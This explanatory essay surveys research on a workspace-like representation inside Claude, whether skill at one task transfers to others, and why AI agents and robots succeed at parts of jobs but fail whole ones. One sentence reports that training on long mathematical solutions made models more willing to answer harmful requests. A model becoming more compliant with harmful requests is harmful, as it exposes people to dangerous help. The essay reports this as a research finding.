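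A workspace should also make one item available to many processes. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across a wider set of sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

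The J-space is also small, like the workspace in Baars's theory. About 25 of its patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point. Yet later layers amplify J-space patterns up to ten times as strongly as random ones.

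Much of the model's work bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the length of a line of text appeared in the J-space when the model needed it to answer a question, but not when the model only had to break its own lines at the right place.

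That second result is relevant to the frame problem, because the question determined which information became widely available. The lens has also shown the model registering things nobody asked about, such as a bug in some code. But everything relevant was in the text the model was given, so the tests don't show that it would recall a power cut from a conversation two days ago.

When researchers blocked Claude's J-space most strongly, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero and its translation and summarising were badly impaired. It could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, and it coped much better with mathematical problems when it could write out the steps. These results support a narrower claim than the one in Anthropic's summary, which says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

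The study doesn't establish that Claude has the whole architecture that global workspace theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues did not find separate specialist modules, and they are unsure whether items compete for entry as sharply as in the brain. Information in the model moves forward through the layers, but in the theory it circulates between regions. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses part of any real workspace.

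The study also does not show that Claude has experiences, and its authors take no position on that question. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, agrees that the findings do not settle it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists outside Anthropic, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They first had several rounds of discussion with one of the study's authors, and Anthropic revised the report partly in response to their questions.

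The finding matters for joining skills because it shows that training can produce a common format, like that of a hub between modules, without anyone specifying it. A controller also has to make choices, and there is a little evidence that the model can do this too. In one test, it had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if the outcome had made it sad. The chosen strategy appeared in the J-space, and swapping it reversed the decision. But this was a single choice between two letters. The J-space experiments didn't test the much more demanding task of keeping track of a goal through the twelve steps of the milk errand and noticing that step six has failed.

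### After training stops

The weights of a robot's network, like those of a language model in a harness, usually stay fixed after release. π0.7's camera history holds up to six frames, taken one second apart. The coached air-fryer routine became a lasting ability only when researchers trained a network on the instructions.

Task-specific training also remains the usual way to get the most demanding movements right. π0.7 can now do several difficult tasks without it, but Physical Intelligence's March 2026 method for precise work has the robot practise each task for a few hours by trial and error. In October 2026 the company opened its models to outside developers, with a service for uploading data and fine-tuning the models. A bakery could use the service to teach a robot to box cakes, but if it trains the network only on cakes, the robot may become worse at folding towels.

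## Does success at one task carry over to others?

Practice at one task can make a machine better or worse at another. A machine that succeeds at a difficult task may not find an easier one any simpler to learn, though people tend to expect it to because they would expect it of a person. Anyone who could beat the world chess champion could surely learn a simpler board game.

Deep Blue's skill at chess could not carry over to other tasks. It judged positions with a formula that weighed features people had chosen for chess alone, such as pawn structure and king safety. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) calls Deep Blue a classic example of narrow AI because nobody could apply its skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming.

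IBM's Watson, which beat two all-time champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, looked more promising because its subject was general knowledge. Experts thought the victory even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, and some doctors hoped to use Watson in medicine. But a quiz clue has a single fact as its answer, while a medical question may require the most likely diagnosis from a description of a patient. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built on top of Watson to answer such questions. It breaks the description into separate pieces of information.

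Someone who worked on Watson's medical training called it "nothing close to a plug and play" in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*. IBM wanted Watson to be an expert in a few types of cancer, not a general practitioner. Part of the quiz program could be reused, but people had to rework it and score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

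### Carrying over a method

More of what DeepMind built for one game carried over to others. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of earlier games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a version without the parts that were specific to Go.

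AlphaZero's network estimates from a board position how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end. A search uses these estimates to explore the best lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the actual results. The improved network guides a better search. People supply only the rules and a way of encoding the board and the moves, so the same procedure works for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

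AlphaZero started from random play and, using about 5,000 specialised chips, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72. In shogi, AlphaZero overtook the champion program in less than two hours. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting each one from random weights.

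AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position would follow each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which instead learns to predict what matters for planning, such as the likely result and any points scored. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. It still received a list of the legal moves in the current position, and it too needed new training for each game.

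A method of learning carried over from Go to chess, which saves engineers the considerable work of writing a new formula for judging positions. This doesn't show that skill at Go helps with chess. Someone could test whether skill at one game helps with another by training a chess-playing network on shogi and comparing it with a network that learns shogi from random weights.

The shogi copy of AlphaZero took about 110,000 training steps to overtake the champion program. If a network that already played chess took 80,000, its chess training would have saved 27% of the steps. If it took 130,000, the transfer would be negative, meaning that the chess training had slowed it down. Silver and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results are not evidence for or against transfer between games.

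### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

The computer scientist François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on a similar distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence, as Chollet defines it, is how efficiently the system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

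Generalisation difficulty means how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. A program that only repeats answers its designer stored has nothing to generalise, so its efficiency is zero even if every answer is right.

Designers can therefore get a high score on one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge, computing power or practice. Deep Blue's designers gave it knowledge of chess and computing power. AlphaGo Zero instead played roughly 5 million practice games, about 27 times as many as a person would play in fifty years at ten games a day. In both cases, designers who want a champion at another game have to supply these resources again.

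In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wanted researchers to stop building a special-purpose system for each job and work towards "educable" systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues adopt this goal.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply exactly because its formal version measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that could do a task, and no general procedure can calculate that length. His ARC puzzles approximate the idea by requiring little outside knowledge and giving only a few examples of each puzzle.

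Language models are an awkward case for Chollet's definition. A model may learn a new game from one page of rules, which looks very efficient, but it has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's fraction includes that earlier training. A household that wants its robot to open a new lock cares only about how much more practice the robot needs, because somebody else has already done the earlier training. A system might therefore be a poor learner by Chollet's standard and still need little practice to learn a new task.

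### One factor behind many scores

Because hundreds of language models have taken the same tests, researchers can study how success at one task goes with success at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general ability, which he called g. Scores of language models show the same pattern. A *general factor* is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. One simple way to extract it is as follows:

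1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1.
5. Divide the variance of this sum by the number of tests. This gives the share of the total variance that the factor explains.

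In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to twelve tests from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, using results from 96 configurations, each a language model at one reasoning setting. The weighted sum had a variance of 9.53 out of a total of 12, so it explained 79.4% of the variance. In a table of random numbers of the same size, the corresponding variance would rarely exceed 1.79. No second factor passed the same kind of check.

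The first factor's large share of the variance is mostly another measure of how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among twelve tests correlated at 0.79, about the average in Zhu's data, the first factor would explain (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, of the variance.

Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and twelve tests, but in 2026 Maimon and colleagues reported eight factors from 60 models and 44 tests. Zhu points out that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping a factor as on the data. *A Neuropsychologically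 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models, and attributes this partly to a flaw in current tests, many of which measure much the same thing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gives each model a single number. It uses a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, when they placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

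score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as the scores of other models link their tests. This makes it useful for tracking progress over several years, as old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. But the method assumes that one scale fits every test, so the index can't be evidence that capability has only one dimension.

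Zhu tested how much information is lost when a model's scores are reduced to a single number by predicting its score on each test from the other eleven. On four tests modelled on paid work and tool use, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 81%. A single number is therefore a good summary but omits some information. The advantage of three factors held only for the kind of prediction method that fitted the data best, and reversed for another kind.

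### Why correlation is not transfer

Suppose that a model's scores on two tests, A and B, both depend on how much computing power went into its training, and that each score also has some independent noise:

A = C + e₁ and B = C + e₂

If C has a variance of 4 across models and each noise term has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 5. The scores share only C, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, and a single factor explains (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variance. If a developer then gives one model extra practice at test A that raises only e₁, its score on B does not change. A single factor can therefore explain 90% of the variance even when practice at one test does not improve performance on the other.

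Real models do share causes of this kind. Newer ones tend to have better data and training methods, which raise many scores together. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is too small to measure this drop precisely, and it could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

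Considerable correlation remained in both studies. Some of it may be due to transfer, and some to causes that neither adjustment removed, such as developers training each new model on mathematics, code and office work at the same time. A correlation also doesn't show the direction of transfer, since practice at task A might help with task B but not the reverse. To find out, researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on the other.

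### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They took one language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematical problems in different ways. In *imitation*, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce correct worked solutions from a larger model. In *reinforcement learning*, another copy wrote its own attempts, a program checked the final answers, and training made successful attempts more likely. The average scores out of 100 were:

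| Four tests of each kind | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list. Their own table prints 60.0, apparently by mistake.)

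Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but imitation more than halved its scores on tasks that need less reasoning. Reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better, perhaps because it caused smaller changes in the model's internal activity and choice of words.

Most of the gains in other reasoning came from one planning test, so the averages make them look broader than they were. The original model scored 10.7 on that test, and both trained copies scored above 65. On the other three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to only 37.5 after imitation, but to 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

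Follow-up studies have weakened the case against imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also saw little transfer when they trained the model on a set of worked solutions once. When they trained it on the same set eight times, many scores outside mathematics dipped and then rose above their starting levels. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and scores for following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

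When the model was trained on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, its score on a science test rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. The model had probably picked up general habits, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little from worked solutions and tended to copy their length. Training on long mathematical solutions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so unwanted effects can carry over too.

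Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation gives imitation less material to learn from. In their first comparison, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution. When they gave imitation as many attempts, including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics. It did even better with material from a mixture of sources, but 90% of that material came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Imitation can evidently pass on broad improvements, but in this case reinforcement learning had largely produced them.

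Some of the apparent transfer may only be practice at taking tests. Before training, Hou and colleagues' model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 45.7%, while one version trained by imitation scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give. The most likely explanation is that the grading program often could not extract an answer from that version's output. Part of the rise to 45.7% may therefore have come from the model learning to format its answers properly rather than from mathematics making it better at law or biology.

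### Transfer that runs one way

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model on one subject each, then tested every copy on all four subjects. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
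| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training the model on logic improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped much less with logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already met a lot of mathematics in its original training, and that practice at any kind of reasoning helped it use what it had learned. If so, the logic training taught it little new mathematics.

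The science results also call for caution, because after training on mathematics, the model still scored only 19.6% on a science test with four options per question, below the 25% expected from guessing. The order of training mattered too. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on this test. Further training on mathematics reduced that to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

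Mathematics may not be the best training subject for producing transfer. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 text-based games. It then solved 63.5% of a set of reasoning problems that were not in its training, more than versions trained on mathematics or programming. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes puzzles and games, so they may have been similar to the games the model trained on.

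Training on one task can also fail to improve the abilities a controller most needs. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that practised proofs with a textbook improved by 4.5 points at reasoning with specialised knowledge, but the benefits did not clearly extend to carrying out prescribed procedures. Unlike a proof, which can take any valid route, a robot's task can require particular steps, such as remembering to put the juice back after moving it.

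### One factor and large gaps

The evidence for uneven ability is strong too. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, yet none of the nine that directed a simulated humanoid got any laundry into the washing machine. Gaps also appear among written tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models, but that the correlation between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. That correlation is weak evidence, because the sample was small and strong models may all have scored near the top of the programming test.

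Researchers call such uneven profiles *jagged*. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains why an average score hides them. A coach who knows that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts can't tell whether she can clear two metres without also knowing the height of each bar. The team therefore used a language model to rate how much each test question demands of 18 abilities, such as working memory, and estimated the level of demand at which an AI system starts to fail for each ability. In the six systems they profiled, scores differed more between abilities than between families of models.

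One factor can explain the differences between models' scores even when each model is much better at some tasks than others, as long as the models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Factor analysis describes how models differ, and rescaling each test's scores removes the test's average difficulty. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on written questions about kitchen work, and 5, 10 and 15 when they control a robot doing that work. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model scores at least 65 points lower on the work than on the questions.

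Even with a strong factor, individual models can have gaps of their own. If the factor explains 79% of the variance on a test, 21% is left unexplained, so a model's score will typically differ from the factor's prediction by √0.21, or about 0.46, of a standard deviation. That is about 9 points on a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

The general factor also depends on which machines and tests are included. Zhu's twelve tests involve no images or robots, and every system tested is a language model. Suppose someone added Deep Blue, a pocket calculator and a towel-folding robot, along with tests of chess, arithmetic and folding. Each added machine would do very well on one test and fail almost all the others. The general factor would shrink, even though the language models had not changed.

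## Do systems that master the parts manage the whole?

A general factor shows that models good at one test tend to be good at others, but not that any of them can use two skills on the same job. The simplest way to test whether a model can do this is to measure its success rate on each part of a job alone, multiply the rates, and compare the product with how often it completes the whole job.

Suppose a robot has to carry the plates from a table, load the dishwasher and wipe the table, and succeeds at each 90% of the time in separate trials. If its failures are independent, it should complete all three in 0.9³, or 73%, of attempts. If it manages only 50%, something is going wrong between the steps. It may be stacking the plates where its arm can't reach them to load the dishwasher.

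If the robot completes the whole job in 85% of homes, it may be noticing mistakes and correcting them. But a high result can also come from failures that share a cause. Suppose the robot's camera doesn't work in the dark, and one kitchen in ten is dark. The robot then fails all three steps in the same kitchens and completes the whole job in 90% of homes without correcting any mistakes.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the exact rule, which holds whether or not the failures are independent:

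P(whole job) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given that step 1 worked) × P(step 3, given that both worked)

The 73% prediction comes from putting the rates from separate trials into this formula. If it is wrong, the robot must be doing some step better or worse in sequence than alone.

Multiplying the success rates on the parts sometimes gives roughly the right success rate for the whole. In *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), models answered 91–94% of questions about chaotic systems correctly, but got every answer right in only 53–76% of dialogues. The dialogues had three to six questions, and multiplying 92% accuracy across that many questions gives 61–78% of dialogues with every answer right.

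### Two facts in one question

In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 language models on questions that needed two facts. The models often gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately, but still got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the *compositionality gap*.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test with newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). A model might know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. The gap is the share of such failures among cases where the model gets both parts right, so a model that always combined them correctly would have a gap of zero. The smallest Llama 3 model had a gap of 72% and the largest 39%, though one version of the largest did no better than a model about a sixth of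 its size.

These models had to answer at once. Reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps first, had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o but 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini, and 41% for DeepSeek-V3 but 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Once a model has written down the name "John Boyne", it only has to answer a second simple question. The models in each pair may differ in other ways too, so the written steps may not explain the whole difference. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) also reports that such gaps narrow but persist as models grow.

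### Chains of problems

Writing out the steps doesn't always close the gap. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) asked models to solve pairs of school mathematics problems step by step, using the answer to the first in the second. In one pair, the first answer is the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands (6). The second problem uses that number as the size of Peter's locker and asks for the size of Timothy's (48).

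Most models scored below the product of their scores on the separate problems. Cheap models fell much further below it than expensive ones, even when both did about equally well on single problems. Some models made mistakes on the first problem because the second distracted them. Others solved the first and then missed a detail in the second.

*R-Horizon* (2025) extended this to longer chains and harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition when given them one at a time. At that rate, it would be expected to complete about 51% of chains of five problems, but it completed only 24.6%. Models often stopped before the last problem, or checked only the current problem and so missed their earlier mistakes.

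The same project also trained a small reasoning model in different ways and tested it on chains of eight easier problems:

| Practice | One problem | Eight in a row, predicted | Eight in a row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

(The predictions are the single scores raised to the eighth power. They are approximate, because the chains used only problems with whole-number answers.)

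Practice on single problems improved the model's results on those problems but slightly worsened its results on chains. Practice on chains of four closed most of the gap, even though the test chains were twice as long. The model therefore did poorly on chains mostly because it lacked practice at combining problems, not because of a fixed limit.

Long chains of steps don't always cause failure either. In November 2026, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* reported that most of sixteen openly available models stayed at or near perfect accuracy through 64 chained steps. At 128 steps, some reasoning models began to fail, but all five ordinary instruction-following models were still perfect. Even 95% success over 128 steps requires about 99.96% reliability at each step. Models can evidently carry a result through many steps when each one is easy, and they seem to start failing when each step is a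 problem in itself.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models more help. A stronger model broke 354 hard mathematics problems into steps. Six other models tried each step alone, then the full problem with a list of the steps and their answers. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every step but never the full problem. Excluding cases that a review attributed to grading errors, the range was 24–37%.

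These shares don't apply to mathematics in general, because the set consisted of problems that a small model had failed as a whole but whose parts it had solved. Even on this set, the failures are less clear-cut than they look. Wang and colleagues revisited 18 failures they had judged genuine and gave another small model the answers to all the steps. It solved 16 of the problems at least once in eight attempts, and five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. On one problem, though, the model failed all eight attempts even though it had solved both steps every time and was given both answers. A different model solved that problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

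Repeated attempts can also create a false gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that a model may solve the first part in one attempt and the second part in another, without ever solving both together. Suppose it solves each of two parts half the time. In four attempts it has a 94% chance of solving each part at least once, and multiplying the two chances gives a predicted 88% for the pair. But its chance of solving both parts together in at least one of the four attempts is only 68%, even if it has no difficulty combining them.

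A system can avoid this loss by saving correct intermediate results, if it can tell which ones are correct. The eight models that Liu and colleagues tested did not save any. They solved both of two unrelated problems 8.2% of the time with one attempt and 33.3% of the time with many attempts (up to 128 for most models).

### Robots that each do part of the job

Few household robots are advanced enough for such a comparison. Rivière and Denain divided kitchen cleaning into three parts: washing dishes in a dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and wiping the cooking surfaces. By February 2026, Figure's humanoid had loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, but it handled only larger items, not forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robot had scrubbed a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and stored things in cabinets, but no robot had done all three parts.

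Robots still lacked some of the skills needed to take out the rubbish. Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag, opened an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, but didn't have to travel from the bag to the bin. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag out of a building, using the elevator, but it has only one arm and can't close a bag. Neither robot had pulled a bag out of an indoor bin. Better coordination would not have helped, because nobody had yet shown a robot doing two of the steps.

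Since then, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has taken out the rubbish, though its task may have been shorter than Epoch's, which ends at an outdoor bin. Figure's humanoid has completed whole tasks in unfamiliar homes, but kitchen cleaning was not among them. So neither result shows one robot doing all three parts of that job.

A single failure rate doesn't show whether a robot lacks skills or coordinates them poorly. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports such a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. In its July tests, Anthropic made a more useful comparison between a trained robot policy working alone and the same policy supervised by a language model. The supervised policy did worse, presumably because the supervisor sometimes overrode good movements. But the drop was small with the best supervisors, and the strongest models already improved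 results on tasks the policy couldn't do alone.

A fair comparison must also include only the parts that the job needs. In Butter-Bench, four models scored 0% at detecting that the user had left, so multiplying their scores on the parts gives zero, yet each model completed 40% of the whole errands.

### An hour and a half at a computer

Computer work is easier to test because software can check the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a set of 108 jobs, and the median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, an AI agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and recovering the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit.

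In the June 2026 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs. On the previous version of the test, where tasks take a person about two minutes, it had scored 83.5%.

The new jobs are about 48 times as long. If each were a string of 48 short tasks with independent failures, the success rate would be 0.835⁴⁸, or less than 0.02%. The new jobs aren't strings of the old tasks, but the difference between 0.02% and the actual 20.6% is too large for independent failures to explain well. Frequent recovery is also unlikely to explain it, since the agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. More probably, only some of the jobs contain something the agents can't do.

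The agents usually managed the clicking and the coding. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. These are mostly failures of the controller. The longest jobs were the hardest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models the researchers compared this way completed a job that takes more than 163 minutes.

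Opus 4.8 also had a partial score of 54.8%. Each job has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score gives credit for those that the final result meets. An expense claim with the right form and receipts but the wrong amount may earn most of the credit and still be sent back to the employee, so a score of 54.8% doesn't mean that more than half the work was done. Partial scores can't be compared with the older test's 83.5%, which counts only complete successes. Even within one test, a model with a higher partial score may complete fewer jobs. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed only 13.0% of the jobs, compared with 18.2% for Opus 4.7.

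METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the same problem differently, using a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists a horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, but only about 3 hours at 80%. Someone who needs the work to succeed four times out of five can therefore only give the model tasks less than a fifth as long.

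These figures also allow a rough test of whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole. If 16-hour tasks were sequences of 3-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the model would complete about 0.8^5.3, or 30%, of the 16-hour tasks. It completes about half. As with OSWorld 2.0, the model does better on whole tasks than multiplying the success rates of the parts would predict, perhaps again because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The comparison is uncertain because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

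### Work for clients and reviewers

Some jobs are judged only when a client accepts or rejects the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The collection has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare an AI system's work on each project with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

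The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026). The index doesn't score the parts of a project, so we can't tell from it whether the agents lacked skills or failed to combine them.

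A study of AI research separates these better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

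The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors' and then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

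The agents' response to criticism is the clearest failure of integration. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Dozens of rounds of review never produced an acceptance. The agents added caveats to their existing findings instead of redesigning the research. They had the information they needed and the engineering skill to run new experiments, but they didn't use that information to guide new experiments.

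Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Still, scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 are not close to acceptance. The researchers repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some on more papers.

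### How fair are whole-task tests?

A test that accepts only complete success can fail an agent for one trivial slip. If the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 were independent, an agent that met each one 94% of the time would complete only about a fifth of the jobs, which is close to Opus 4.8's result. But that agent's partial score would be around 94%, while Opus 4.8's was 54.8%. On the jobs it didn't complete, Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on average, so most of its failures were not near misses. The low scores from the NeurIPS reviewers weren't due to a trivial slip either.

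A more serious objection is that the agents had poor tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that the main official results for OSWorld 2.0 come from agents that typically worked only through the screen, by clicking and typing. Its own agent can also run commands directly on the computer, which is often a faster way to search files or process a long document. Some of the failures in the official results may therefore be due to the harness. Similarly, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index isn't due to newer models alone, because the July runs also used stronger agent software.

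Whole-task tests also go out of date within months, as Holson's household challenges for robots largely did. The best result in the OSWorld 2.0 paper is from June 2026 and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it is good evidence about agents at that time but a poor guide to what agents can complete now.

### Is the gap closing?

Answering this question requires scores for the parts and the whole on the same test at two dates. Agents' Last Exam comes closest to providing them. It consists of professional jobs from 55 fields, which agents do in real software (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Its results include both full passes and a partial score. The June figures below come from The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, and the later ones from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, an undated ranking that includes models released in late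 September.

| Test | Earlier leader | Later leader |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, successful projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (autumn 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial score | 42.8% (June 2026) | 77.4% (autumn 2026) |

Agents are completing far more whole jobs than they did a few months earlier. But on Agents' Last Exam their partial scores rose even more, so the gap between partial scores and the completion rate grew from about 19 points to 31. The June figures may come from an earlier version of the exam with different tasks, which would explain some of the change.

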